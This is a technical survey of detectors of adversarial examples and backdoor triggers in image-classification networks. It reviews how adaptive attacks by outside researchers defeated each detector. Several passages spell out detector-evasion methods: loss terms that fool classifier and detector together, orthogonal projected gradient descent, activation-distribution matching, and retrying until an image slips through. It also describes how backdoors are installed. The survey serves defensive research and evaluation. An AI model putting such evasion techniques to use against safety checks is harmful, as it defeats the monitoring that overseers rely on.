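Here $z$ is the list of activations in one layer for a value invariant, or the pair of predictions for a provenance invariant. The $z_i$ are training examples, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Training chooses the non-negative weights $\alpha_i$ and the positive offset $\rho$ so that $h$ is at least zero for most normal examples. By design, an input far from all the training examples scores about $-\rho$ and counts as abnormal.

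*Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) points out that a network with $R$ hidden layers needs $R$ value invariants and $R-1$ provenance invariants, for a total of $2R-1$ models. Each model gives a probability that the input is normal. A final one-class machine uses all these probabilities to determine whether to raise an alarm.

NIC's detection rate depends heavily on the shape of the boundary. On handwritten digits attacked with FGSM, NIC caught every attack when it used the exponential formula above, 89% with a polynomial formula and 22% with a linear one. Replacing the support vector machines with a nearest-neighbour method reduced the rate to 14%.

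### Which attacks break which invariant

Ma and colleagues tested NIC on 13 networks and 11 attacks, using 100 attacked images for each attack and network. Seven of the attacks use gradients to compute a small change. The other four change the picture more visibly, by adding black spots like dirt on a lens, making the whole image lighter or darker, pasting on a rectangle, or adding the trigger of a backdoored network. A detection rate of 100% on 100 images is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

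On handwritten digits, NIC caught every gradient attack, with false positive rates of 2.5% to 3.8%. On CIFAR-10 it caught at least 91% of each attack and wrongly flagged about 4% of normal images. On ImageNet it caught over 90% in most settings, with a low of 89% for DeepFool on one network, but the false positive rate was higher, ranging from 7.2% to 14.6%. In the tests of visible changes, the false positive rate reached 15.9%.

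They also measured how well each kind of invariant works alone. The table gives detection rates for some of the gradient attacks. The targeted attacks, both by Carlini and Wagner, aim for the class right after the true one in the list of classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: provenance | CIFAR-10: values | CIFAR-10: both | ImageNet: provenance | ImageNet: values | ImageNet: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
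| FGSM | 52% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| FGSM repeated in small steps | 64% | 100% | 100% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 69% | 78% | 91% | 81% | 53% | 90% |
| Carlini–Wagner, short distance | 89% | 82% | 96% | 84% | 90% | 96% |
| Carlini–Wagner, few pixels | 98% | 63% | 98% | 100% | 29% | 100% |

FGSM's slight changes to every pixel add up to unusual values in the first few layers. Provenance helps less there because early layers detect simple features, and their derived models predict the class poorly. An attack on a few pixels disturbs only a small number of neurons in each layer, so the values as a whole stay close to normal, but those neurons activate an unusual set in later layers and the predicted class changes abruptly. DeepFool and the short-distance attack limit the total change but not how it is spread, and they can violate either invariant.

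Combining the checks raises the false positive rate. On CIFAR-10, the provenance check alone wrongly flagged 2.6% of normal images, the value check alone 1.2%, and the combination 3.8%. On ImageNet the figures were 5.8%, 1.4% and 7.2%. In both cases the combined rate is the sum of the other two, so the checks apparently flag different normal images, and NIC flags both sets. The 7.2% may also be too low, since the paper's main results give 13.8% for the same network, Inception v3. The rival detectors in the comparison had false positive rates of 8% to 15% on ImageNet, so NIC's advantage there is uncertain.

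### Why a trigger shows up at the altered layer

Provenance worked best against backdoors. In the attack that Ma and colleagues tested, the attacker analyses a trained network to design a patch, then retrains a limited number of neurons so that the patch produces a chosen answer. Before the altered layer, the network processes a face with a patch much as it would the face alone. At the altered layer, the activations suddenly switch to indicating the attacker's target.

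One example is a network that recognizes 2,622 people and identifies anyone with the trigger as the actor A.J. Buckley. For a typical clean photograph of another actor, Mark Pellegrino, the derived model for layer 17 gives Pellegrino a probability of 0.89, and the one for layer 18 gives 0.90. When the trigger is added, the layer 17 model still gives Pellegrino 0.87, but the layer 18 model gives Buckley 0.93. Triggered photographs of two other actors show the same change between these layers. The activation values in layer 18 are also abnormal, though the change in provenance is larger.

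Across this network and two backdoored digit classifiers, the provenance check alone caught every triggered image, while the value check alone caught between 46% and 76%. But NIC cannot distinguish a backdoored network from one that is merely vulnerable to an adversarial patch, because both can produce such a jump.

The sharpness of the jump may also depend on how the attacker installed the backdoor. Retraining a limited number of neurons concentrates the change. If a network instead learned its backdoor from poisoned data throughout training, it might move towards the target class over several layers, which would be harder to notice by comparing neighbouring layers. The tests did not include such a network.

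NIC also detected all the darkened, brightened and spotted images that fooled a classifier. Like the detectors that read on/off codes, it may have been reacting only to how strange the images were.

### The 2021 comparison

Two years later, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), who had not built NIC, tested it alongside seven other detectors in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*. They trained their own classifiers and attacked them without taking the detectors into account, so "white-box" and "black-box" in the table refer to what the attacker knows about the classifier. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

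| Images | White-box attacks caught, average | Black-box attacks caught, average | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.8% | 99.9% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.7% | 58.2% | 10.1% |
| SVHN | 85.7% | 79.8% | 10.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 10.1% |

The false positive rates are nearly identical because Aldahdooh and colleagues more or less chose them. A one-class support vector machine has a setting that limits the share of training examples left outside the boundary, and they set it to 10% for the final decision. They therefore allowed NIC more than twice as many false alarms on CIFAR-10 as its creators had, but it still caught far fewer attacks.

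NIC's lowest detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 43.6%, for FGSM with a maximum change of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The original NIC paper had reported 100% for FGSM on the same dataset. The rate rose to 58.5% at a maximum change of 16 and 87.3% at 32. Yet NIC caught all the images from projected gradient descent, a many-step relative of FGSM, at a maximum change of 8, possibly because a many-step attack keeps altering the image after the class has changed and so moves the activations further from normal.

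On CIFAR-10, NIC also caught only 51.6% of images from an attack that alters a few influential pixels, and 48.8% of images that the attacker had just shifted and rotated. On SVHN, its lowest detection rates were about 60%, for FGSM with a maximum change of 16 and for a black-box attack on individual pixels. It caught more of the FGSM images, 67.4%, when the maximum change was 8, so larger changes were not always easier to detect.

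Aldahdooh and colleagues describe their results as largely consistent with the original ones and attribute the "little difference" to not having tuned the support vector machines, which would have taken too long. That may account for part of the gap, but 43.6% against 100% is a large difference. They also compressed any layer with more than 5,000 values to 5,000 components, so their version of NIC used less information from the large layers. A user without the original team's settings should probably expect figures closer to those of Aldahdooh and colleagues.

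The perfect scores on Tiny ImageNet, by contrast, are oddly high. NIC caught every image from 21 attack settings, including slight changes and simple rotations, even though Tiny ImageNet is a harder dataset than CIFAR-10. A difference in how the clean and attacked images were prepared could explain this, though this is only a guess.

Despite its weaknesses, NIC had the highest average detection rate of the eight detectors against white-box attacks on all four datasets. Against black-box attacks on CIFAR-10, it caught far fewer than two others. Aldahdooh and colleagues' own detector caught 93.0%, and a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an input's neighbours are spread around it, caught 88.8%.

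NIC was also among the detectors that needed the most computing resources. Ma and colleagues measured 3% to 4% extra running time on digits and 18% to 28% on ImageNet, and noted that many of the checks can run in parallel with the classifier. Aldahdooh and colleagues gave it the highest rating for training computation, storage and delay, because it needs models for every layer and can only decide once all of them have finished. They therefore did not test it on one set of attacks.

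*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026), a more recent detector, follows the flow of activation directly instead of attaching a classifier to each layer. The paper suggests that NIC's derived models may contain redundant information that hinders detection. NeuroTrace turns each run of the network into a graph whose nodes are neurons, or groups of neurons, with activation above a threshold, and whose connections carry the network's weights. A second neural network then learns to tell graphs of normal images from graphs of attacked ones.

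On CIFAR-10, NeuroTrace classified 97% to 99% of images correctly when it was trained and tested on the same attack. It scored 97% to 100% when trained on white-box attacks and tested on black-box ones, or the reverse, but judging by the percentages, those test sets probably had only about 60 images. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, nearly ten times the size of the FGSM change that NIC often missed, so these results are weak evidence that NeuroTrace can detect subtle attacks. Unlike NIC, NeuroTrace needs attack examples for training, and building each graph took 16 to 21 seconds. Ben Hmida and Khan have not yet tested it against an attacker who tries to evade it.

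### An attack by NIC's own creators

Ma and colleagues ran such a test. They first made NIC harder to evade by multiplying the activations by random factors and rounding the results up or down before training the invariants. Different random choices produce different detectors, and NIC picks among them at run time. The test used the majority vote of three detectors.

The attacker knew everything about the network and the detectors, and wanted to change the answer to any other class while keeping this sum small:

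$$\|x'-x\|_2+\sum_l\|a_l(x')-a_l(x)\|_2+\sum_l\|D_l(x')-D_l(x)\|_2$$

The first term keeps the altered image $x'$ close to the original $x$. The second keeps the activations in every layer close to those for $x$, to avoid violating the value invariants. The third keeps the derived predictions close, to avoid violating the provenance invariants. Since rounding leaves no useful gradient, the attack began with a random search for an altered image that the detectors accepted.

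The attack uses a constant to balance keeping the change to an image small against changing its predicted class. When this constant was kept between 0.001 and 1,000,000, a range taken from earlier work, the attack failed every time. Without that limit, it succeeded on 97% of both the digit and CIFAR-10 images. NIC therefore made the attack harder but did not stop an informed attacker.

On handwritten digits, the mean distance between original and altered images was 3.98. This is 1.4 times the 2.80 that an adaptive attack had needed against another defence, feature squeezing, which compares the network's predictions before and after simplifying the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 3.98 is about the same as turning 16 black pixels completely white. Many of the images that got past even one detector were unrecognizable to people.

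The detectors also slowed the attack. On a desktop computer, making an adversarial image took about 1 second without a detector, 420 seconds with one and 1,200 seconds with three, which is the source of the claim that NIC makes attacks take 1,200 times as long. The time rose roughly in proportion to the number of detectors, so adding more would slow this attack without making it infeasible, and an attacker who needs only a few images can wait 20 minutes for each.

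The randomness is even weaker evidence of robustness than these numbers suggest, because attackers have standard ways around it. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe how an attacker can average the gradient over many random transformations, or replace a step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation when computing which way to change the input. The second method works easily on rounding, because a rounded number is always close to the original. Ma and colleagues used a random search instead, so their test measured how well NIC withstands that search.

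The attack's objective may be a bigger weakness. To change the answer, the attacker must change the activations in the last layers, but the second and third terms pull them back towards those of the original image. This conflict probably explains why the attack failed until the constant could grow without limit. NIC accepts any image whose activations look normal, even if they differ from those of the original image, so an attacker who wants a dog classified as a bird would do better to imitate the activations of real birds.

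Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) designed an attack of this kind in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*. It alters a batch of images together so that their activations in each layer have the same distribution as those of natural images from the target classes. They tested it on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, with a maximum change of 0.03 per pixel. When the attack imitated natural images only in layer 5, a test on that layer flagged 3% of groups of 100 images, but a test on layer 14 flagged every group. This supports NIC's premise that a detector should check many layers. But when the attack targeted all layers at once, it changed the class of 97% of the images, and no test on a single layer flagged more than 3% of the groups. Making 1,000 such images took 10 minutes on an ordinary graphics processor.

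Kaya and colleagues did not try their attack on NIC, and the outcome is hard to predict. The attack matches each layer separately, while NIC also checks whether neighbouring layers agree about the image. They found that an altered image can resemble one natural image in one layer and a different one in another. If both natural images show birds, the derived models would predict "bird" at both layers, and the provenance invariants would probably hold, although an unusual combination of the two images could still reveal the attack. Apart from the test by NIC's creators, there appears to be no published adaptive attack on it, so its resistance to a stronger one is unknown.

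## Detectors tested by attackers who know how they work

Outside researchers have attacked several other detectors that, like NIC, examine a network's hidden layers, and each detector did much worse than its creators had reported.

In a 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner carried out the first large re-evaluation, testing ten detectors from seven papers. Three used hidden-layer activations. For each detector, they began with an ordinary attack on the classifier that ignored the detector. For most detectors, they then designed a loss (the quantity that gradient descent lowers) that covered both the classifier and the detector.

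Their ordinary attack has a confidence setting, $\kappa$, that turned out to matter for several later detectors. Let $Z_i(x')$ be the network's score for class $i$ before it converts the scores to probabilities, and $t$ the target class. The attack lowers

$$\ell(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

With $\kappa=0$, the attack gains nothing by continuing once the target class has the highest score, so the image ends up barely across the class boundary. With a larger $\kappa$, the attack continues until the target class's score leads by $\kappa$. The resulting high-confidence adversarial example lies deeper inside the wrong class and differs somewhat more from the original.

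### Three detectors that read hidden layers

Metzen and colleagues attached a second neural network to the classifier's intermediate layers and trained it to tell natural images from adversarial ones. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that on CIFAR-10 it caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as FGSM. They also tested it against their own attack, which was not yet designed to evade the detector. The best detector they could train caught 81% of these adversarial images and wrongly flagged 28% of normal ones.

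To evade it deliberately, they treated the classifier and the detector as a single classifier with an eleventh class, "adversarial". If $D(x)$ is positive when the detector raises an alarm and negative otherwise, the score of the new class is

$$G_{11}(x)=(D(x)+1)\cdot\max_{j\le 10}Z_j(x)$$

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 5. The eleventh class scores 6 and wins if $D(x)=0.2$, but scores 4 and loses to the top ordinary class if $D(x)=-0.2$. An attack that makes the combined classifier choose an ordinary wrong class has therefore fooled both networks. The formula also keeps the new score on the same scale as the others. This matters because the attack uses one constant to weigh the loss against the size of the change, and no constant works well if the loss varies by several orders of magnitude.

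The attack defeated the detector completely. The mean straight-line distance between original and altered images rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but people still could not see the difference. Carlini and Wagner also crafted images of handwritten digits against a substitute detector they had trained on different data, and 84% of these images also evaded the real detector. High-confidence images evaded it 98% of the time but were 28% more distorted.

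Li and Li's detector uses statistics of the convolutional layers' outputs. It applies principal component analysis (PCA), which re-expresses a list of numbers along the directions in which the data vary most, and gives each layer's result to a linear SVM. The SVMs form a cascade that accepts an image only if every SVM accepts it. Li and Li reported that, on ImageNet, the first SVM caught 80% of images from an early attack with no false alarms.

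A cascade needs a very low false positive rate at each stage, because every stage can reject a normal image. If five independent stages each wrongly flagged 40% of normal images, together they would reject 92% of them. Against Carlini and Wagner's ordinary attack, the first stage caught 62% of altered digits with a false positive rate of 37%, and 56% of altered CIFAR-10 images with a rate of 40%. The full cascade wrongly rejected 92% of normal digits and 98% of normal CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner did not need a special loss to attack the cascade. They did not test it on ImageNet, but they cited evidence that ImageNet classifiers are easier to attack.

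Feinman and colleagues' detector estimates how densely normal images surround a new image in the last hidden layer. For an image $x$ that the network assigns to class $t$, the kernel density is

$$K(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a(x)-a(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $X_t$ is the set of training images of that class and $a(\cdot)$ gives the last hidden layer's activations. This is the exponential similarity that SafetyNet and NIC also use, here averaged over the class. The detector flags an image if its density is too low.

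On CIFAR-10 the premise was wrong. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image had a higher density than the original, so no threshold could have made the detector useful. On handwritten digits it did catch the ordinary attack, and Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to evade it:

$$\ell_2(x')=\max(-\log K(x')-\varepsilon,\;0)$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to the median of $-\log K$ over the training images. The penalty disappears once the altered image has a higher density than half of the training images, and the attack stops optimizing against the detector. The attack works in two phases, first changing the predicted class and then modifying the image until the detector accepts it.

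This attack succeeded too, but the mean distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, close to the 3.98 in NIC's own adaptive test. People begin to notice changes of that size. The attacker didn't need the defender's data, since the attack worked equally well, with the same distortion, when the defender used 95% of the training images and the attacker had only the other 5%.

Attacks on a detector that doesn't read a hidden layer show most clearly how much the choice of loss matters. The detector switches off random neurons, a technique called dropout, and flags an image if the network's output varies too much from run to run. Carlini and Wagner first added an eleventh class, as before, but the detector still caught 60% of the images, which made it look fairly robust. No constant balanced the terms of this loss, because the measure of variation came from probabilities, which range over several orders of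 magnitude. They then sampled several versions of the network, each with different neurons off, and summed the ordinary loss over all of them. An image that every version assigns to the target class also shows little variation, so this attack fooled the detector 98% of the time.

Carlini and Wagner nonetheless found dropout the most promising defence. It increased the distortion an attacker needed on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, although the changes were still imperceptible.

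### Why handwritten digits misled researchers

Many researchers had tested their detectors only on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. These images are unusually easy to protect, partly because each digit sits in the middle of a frame whose outer pixels are almost always exactly zero. Typical attacks make some of those pixels slightly positive, which is easy to detect.

Carlini and Wagner showed that one of the ten detectors inadvertently relied on the border pixels of MNIST images. The detector applied PCA to the pixels, and adversarial images had unusually large values in the last components, along which normal images vary least. The last 74 of the 784 components accounted for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images because they consisted mostly of border pixels, which an attacker can leave unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame, the same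 analysis found no difference between natural and adversarial images.

Carlini and Wagner suggest that kernel density helped on digits because the detector works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares an image with stored examples. Earlier work had found that similar methods make digits harder to attack. Border pixels do not explain why kernel density helped. An attacker who has to come close to real examples of the wrong class must change a digit visibly, but an invisible change is enough for a CIFAR-10 image. A high detection rate on digits, such as NIC's 100% against gradient attacks, is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on photographs.

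### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Kernel density measures how close an image's neighbours are. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed measuring how their number grows with distance instead. (They are a different group from the NIC team.) If doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by four, the data around it behave like a flat surface, with two dimensions. If the number grows eightfold, they behave like a solid with three. In general, a ball's volume grows in proportion to $r^m$ in $m$ dimensions, and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is the $m$ that fits the growth around one point. From the distances $r_1\le\dots\le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours, the estimate is

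$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an estimated dimension of about 1.4, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give about 7.1. Similar distances indicate many dimensions because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface.

Ma, Li and colleagues argued that adversarial images should have a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Natural images vary in relatively few ways, but an attack can change every pixel independently and move the image slightly away from the natural ones. The altered image's neighbours then tend to come from several groups of images, which together span more dimensions than any one group.

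Their detector computes one LID estimate for each layer, using the distances between an image's activation profile and those of its $k$ nearest neighbours. The neighbours come from a batch of only 100 normal images, and $k$ is 20 or 30. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the estimates into a probability that the image is adversarial. They trained it on adversarial images, normal images, and normal images with random noise of the same size as the attacks. They included the noisy images so that it would not simply learn to flag any disturbance, which is the main doubt about detectors that use on/off codes.

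On CIFAR-10, the LID detector's AUROC was 0.82 for FGSM and 0.99 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 0.65 and 0.91 for kernel density. A detector trained on FGSM attacks alone still reached 0.93 on Carlini and Wagner's attack. Ma, Li and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that added a penalty for high LID at one layer. Against a detector using only that layer, the attack failed on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images, 97.2% of house-number images and all handwritten digits, and it failed on every image when all layers were used.

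Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, concluded instead that the attack failed because its search got stuck. The attack had no limit on how far it could change an image, and such an attack can always succeed, if only by turning the image into a real example of another class. The gradient gives a direction relative to the image's current $k$ nearest neighbours, but those neighbours change as the image moves, and the direction is then no longer right.

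They made high-confidence adversarial examples without using the detector, instead of trying to repair the search. They changed each pixel by at most 0.015 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the altered images and 98% of unaltered ones, so it could barely tell them apart. A likely reason is that a high-confidence example is no longer near a class boundary, and its neighbours may all come from the wrong class, as they would for a natural image of that class.

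In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (2018), Lu, Chen and Yu also tested different confidence levels, along with attacks crafted on another network. LID was ineffective against the transferred examples. Ma, Li and colleagues had called their detector a proof of concept and left attack confidence to future work. Their measurements were accurate for the attacks they used, but they ran those attacks with default settings, and changing one setting removed the signature.

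### AmI and the neurons for noses

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) built the detector AmI for VGG-Face, a face-recognition network that some of them later used to test NIC. AmI is based on the idea that a network should recognize a face by features that people can also see. An adversarial photograph of an actress has the same eyes, nose and mouth as the original, so if the network recognizes someone else, it must be relying on something other than those features.

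AmI first finds "attribute witnesses", Tao and colleagues' term for the neurons that respond to each facial feature. To find the witnesses for the nose, they pasted other people's noses onto a face and kept the neurons in each layer that changed by more than the layer's median change. They then pasted the original nose onto other faces and kept the neurons that changed by no more than the median. A neuron that passed both tests in most of ten training images counted as a witness. Each feature had fewer than 20 witnesses per layer, in layers described as having 64 to 4,096 neurons.

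AmI then runs a second copy of the network with altered activations. It strengthens each witness's value $v$ to

$$v'=\epsilon v+\left(1-e^{-(v-\min)/(\beta\sigma)}\right)v$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' values, $\epsilon$ is 1.15 and $\beta$ is 60. The multiplier starts at 1.15 and approaches 2.15 for large values, and $\beta$ determines how quickly it rises. AmI also weakens other neurons with unusually high values, and trims and rescales the output of some layers. If the two copies recognize different people, it raises an alarm.

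Tao and colleagues reported that AmI had an average detection rate of 94% over seven kinds of attack, with 9.9% false positives. Feature squeezing, which simplifies the input, caught 55% with 23.3% false positives. When Tao and colleagues tested AmI's parts separately, weakening the non-witness neurons alone still caught at least 83% of images from most attacks. Strengthening the witnesses alone caught only 8% to 19% of images with an adversarial patch or glasses. Much of AmI's detection may therefore have come from disturbing the network's calculation, which can undo a fragile attack, rather than from the features of the face.

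Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, cut AmI's detection rate to 0% with an attack that changed no pixel by more than 0.01. Carlini picked a wrong identity at random and made a high-confidence example using only the original network. The image evaded detection if AmI's altered copy of the network gave the same wrong answer. If it didn't, Carlini tried again. This always succeeded eventually, with a median of 25 attempts.

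The 0% applies only to the images left after this selection. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts implies a chance of about 2.7%, so AmI would have rejected roughly 97% of the images Carlini generated. AmI would usually detect an attacker who could not test images against it beforehand, but an attacker with a copy of AmI can easily make 25 attempts and submit only the one that works. The result also covers only untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network recognizes any wrong person. Carlini expected an attack designed for AmI to be much more efficient.

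Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, later defended AmI in part. They found its performance depends heavily on $\beta$. With the published value of 60, AmI caught 19% of images from one patch attack, compared with the reported 97%. They matched the reported figure exactly with $\beta=8$, but other attacks required values between 12 and 19. A defender has to choose one value before knowing which attack is coming, and no single value could have achieved all the original detection rates.

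They also reproduced Carlini's 0% detection with $\beta=60$, then set $\beta$ to 5 and caught all the examples that AmI had missed. This is a weak defence of AmI. A lower $\beta$ strengthens the witnesses more and probably makes the two copies disagree more often on normal faces too, but Ma, Ye and Mehnaz gave no false positive rate for the new setting. The attack images had also been selected to evade the old setting. Athalye and colleagues had already recommended attacking a defence again whenever it is modified, which here would have meant repeating Carlini's procedure with $\beta=5$.

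### Dense-Layer-Analysis

Dense-Layer-Analysis (DLA) assumes less about what the signature looks like. To build it, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) recorded the activations of every dense layer, a layer whose neurons each receive input from every neuron in the previous layer. They joined each image's activations into one sequence and trained a second network with six dense layers, the alarm model, to distinguish normal images from adversarial ones by these sequences.

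The F1 score combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. On handwritten digits, DLA scored above 0.97 for each attack when trained on that attack. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.73 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.82 to 0.86 for the others. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a detector that flags everything scores 0.67 if half of the inputs are attacks. DLA's mean error rates on CIFAR-10 were 22% for false alarms and 16% for missed attacks.

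Sperl and colleagues found some evidence that the alarm model detects attacks in particular. Adding equally strong random noise to normal images reduced its scores by 10% at worst. An alarm model trained on the network's ordinary mistakes could not learn to recognize them. The activation sequence from an attacked image therefore seems to differ from that of an image the network simply gets wrong.

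Sperl and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, using the loss that Carlini and Wagner had used against similar detectors. On digits, it succeeded 99% of the time, with a mean distance 62% larger than without DLA. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 84.1% of the time, and the mean distance rose 36-fold, from 0.14 to 5.06. They considered this a significant security improvement.

### Fooling two networks at once

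Two years later, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues attacked DLA and three other detectors with a better search in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). They first examined why fooling a classifier and a detector at the same time is so hard.

An attacker who faces only a classifier can fix a maximum change and then push the image as far as possible towards the wrong class. The maximum is easy to enforce, by resetting any pixel that goes beyond it, so gradient descent has to deal with only one complicated function. A detector adds another complicated function, and attackers usually combine the two in a weighted sum:

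$$\mathcal L(x')+\lambda\,g(x')$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is low when the classifier chooses the target class, $g$ is the detector's score and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If $\lambda$ is too high, the attack keeps lowering a detector score that is already low enough, while the classifier still gives the right answer. If it is too low, the attack keeps increasing the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer, while the detector still flags the input. Bryniarski and colleagues call this "perturbation waste", because the attack uses up its permitted change on a goal it has already reached. A $\lambda$ that works at the start of the search may be wrong by the end, and in the worst case no fixed value works throughout.

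Their first solution, selective gradient descent, has no $\lambda$. Each step lowers only $\mathcal L$ if the classifier doesn't yet predict the target class, and only $g$ if it does. The two goals can still conflict, since a step that fools the classifier may undo progress against the detector.

Orthogonal projected gradient descent removes the conflicting part of each step. Let $a$ be the direction that lowers the classifier's loss fastest and $b$ the direction that lowers the detector's score fastest. While the classifier still gives the wrong class for the attacker's purposes, the attack moves along

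$$u=a-\frac{a\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b$$

Since $u\cdot b=0$, a small step along $u$ leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. Once the classifier outputs the target class, $a$ and $b$ swap roles.

In the toy network with two inputs, the original input is $(1.0,\,0.9)$. The class changes when $x_1$ no longer exceeds $x_2$, and the detector flags any input with $x_2$ above 0.92. Moving along $a=(-1,1)$ changes the class fastest, but it raises $x_2$ and is soon flagged. Moving along $b=(0,-1)$ takes $x_2$ away from the detector's threshold fastest. The formula gives $u=(-1,0)$, so the attack lowers $x_1$, leaves $x_2$ unchanged and reaches the class boundary at $(0.9,\,0.9)$ without being flagged.

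Bryniarski and colleagues attacked DLA using its original code and trained models. They also attacked the Honeypot defence, in which the defender plants backdoors in the network, each triggered by a pattern of small squares. A search for adversarial examples tends to find these easy shortcuts, and the detector recognizes the activation profile they produce. On CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUROC of 0.994 against FGSM.

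The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 attacks that produced a randomly chosen wrong class and evaded the detector. The columns differ in the maximum change per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1, and in the detector's false positive rate. A 50% false positive rate is unrealistically strict because the detector would reject half of all normal images.

| Detector and attack | Change 0.01, 5% false positives | Change 0.01, 50% false positives | Change 0.031, 5% false positives | Change 0.031, 50% false positives |
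|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLA, selective | 83.0% | 44.1% | 100% | 86.5% |
| DLA, orthogonal | 37.4% | 16.3% | 100% | 71.8% |
| Honeypot, selective | 99.8% | 50.5% | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| Honeypot, orthogonal | 100% | 93.0% | 100% | 92.0% |

In earlier evaluations with a change of 0.01, attackers had succeeded at most 13% of the time against DLA and at most 2% against the Honeypot defence. The teams that built both detectors confirmed that the new images evaded them. Attacking CIFAR-10 images took a few minutes on a single graphics processor. The two other detectors in the study, which do not read hidden layers, failed in the same way.

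Given these results, the 36-fold increase in distance for DLA seems to reflect an inefficient search more than the strength of the detector. The mean distance in that earlier test was 5.06, but every attack here succeeded at a 5% false positive rate with a much smaller change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and none of them changed by more than 0.031, so the straight-line distance was at most $0.031\times\sqrt{3072}\approx1.7$.

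The orthogonal attack did better than the selective one against the Honeypot defence, but the selective attack was more than twice as successful against DLA when the changes were small. Someone who had tried only the orthogonal attack at 0.01 could have concluded that DLA still stopped most attacks.

### What counts as a convincing test

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences published with an adaptive test rose from close to zero in 2017 to about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which had undergone adaptive tests, and reduced the robustness of every one without new techniques. In their view, the earlier testers had the right tools but often reused an attack designed for another defence, or built one so complicated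 that they couldn't tell why it failed.

One of their cases is a detector that adds random noise to an image and uses the final layer's class scores to measure how the predicted class's lead over the other classes changes. Adversarial images can stand out in two opposite ways. If an image is barely across a boundary, noise often pushes it back. If the attack has made the network abnormally confident, noise reduces the predicted class's lead. The detector's creators had tested it with an attack that averaged over many samples of noise, which prevents noise from pushing the image back across the boundary. But the attack also kept raising the network's confidence, which makes the image easier to detect in the second way.

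Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because even a perfect search for its optimum can end at an image that the detector catches. NIC's own adaptive test may have had a similar flaw, since part of its loss pulled the activations back towards those of the original image. To fix the problem, Tramèr and colleagues took a natural image $x_t$ from another class and made the altered image's scores $z(x')$ match it:

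$$\min_{x'}\ \|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The attackers used a new loss to give an altered image the scores of an ordinary photograph, so that it was neither too close to the boundary nor too confident. With a maximum change of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, the detection rate fell from the claimed 71.4% to 17%, or to 10% for a version with ten sources of noise. When the attackers also averaged the loss over the noise, the detection rate fell to zero. The attack fooled the classifier every time. They expected it to work less well on a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, because its scores are harder to manipulate, but left the combination of the detector and such a classifier as an open question.

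The three groups of critics, which share several members, recommend similar tests. They say a paper should state what the attacker knows and how much the attacker can change the input, which the AmI paper did not do. They also recommend testing the finished detector against a strong attack designed for it, on more than handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner want papers to report the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1% and to include code. Seven of the ten detectors they tested had no code available, so they had to rebuild those detectors themselves.

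Athalye and colleagues add that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust. They also suggest running several attacks on each image and counting the defence as having failed on that image if any attack succeeds, because averaging over attacks can hide a weakness.

Tramèr and colleagues advise starting the attack with the simplest loss that covers the whole defence and adding to it only if it fails. They also recommend checking that improving the loss actually lowers the detection rate, and trying search methods that do not use gradients. No automatic procedure can replace this work. Bryniarski and colleagues likewise warn against applying their own attack blindly, because a new detector may fail in a different way.

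A detector that withstands attackers who know how it works may still fail against a better attack later. Some newer detectors that read activations, such as NeuroTrace, have not been shown to withstand such attackers.

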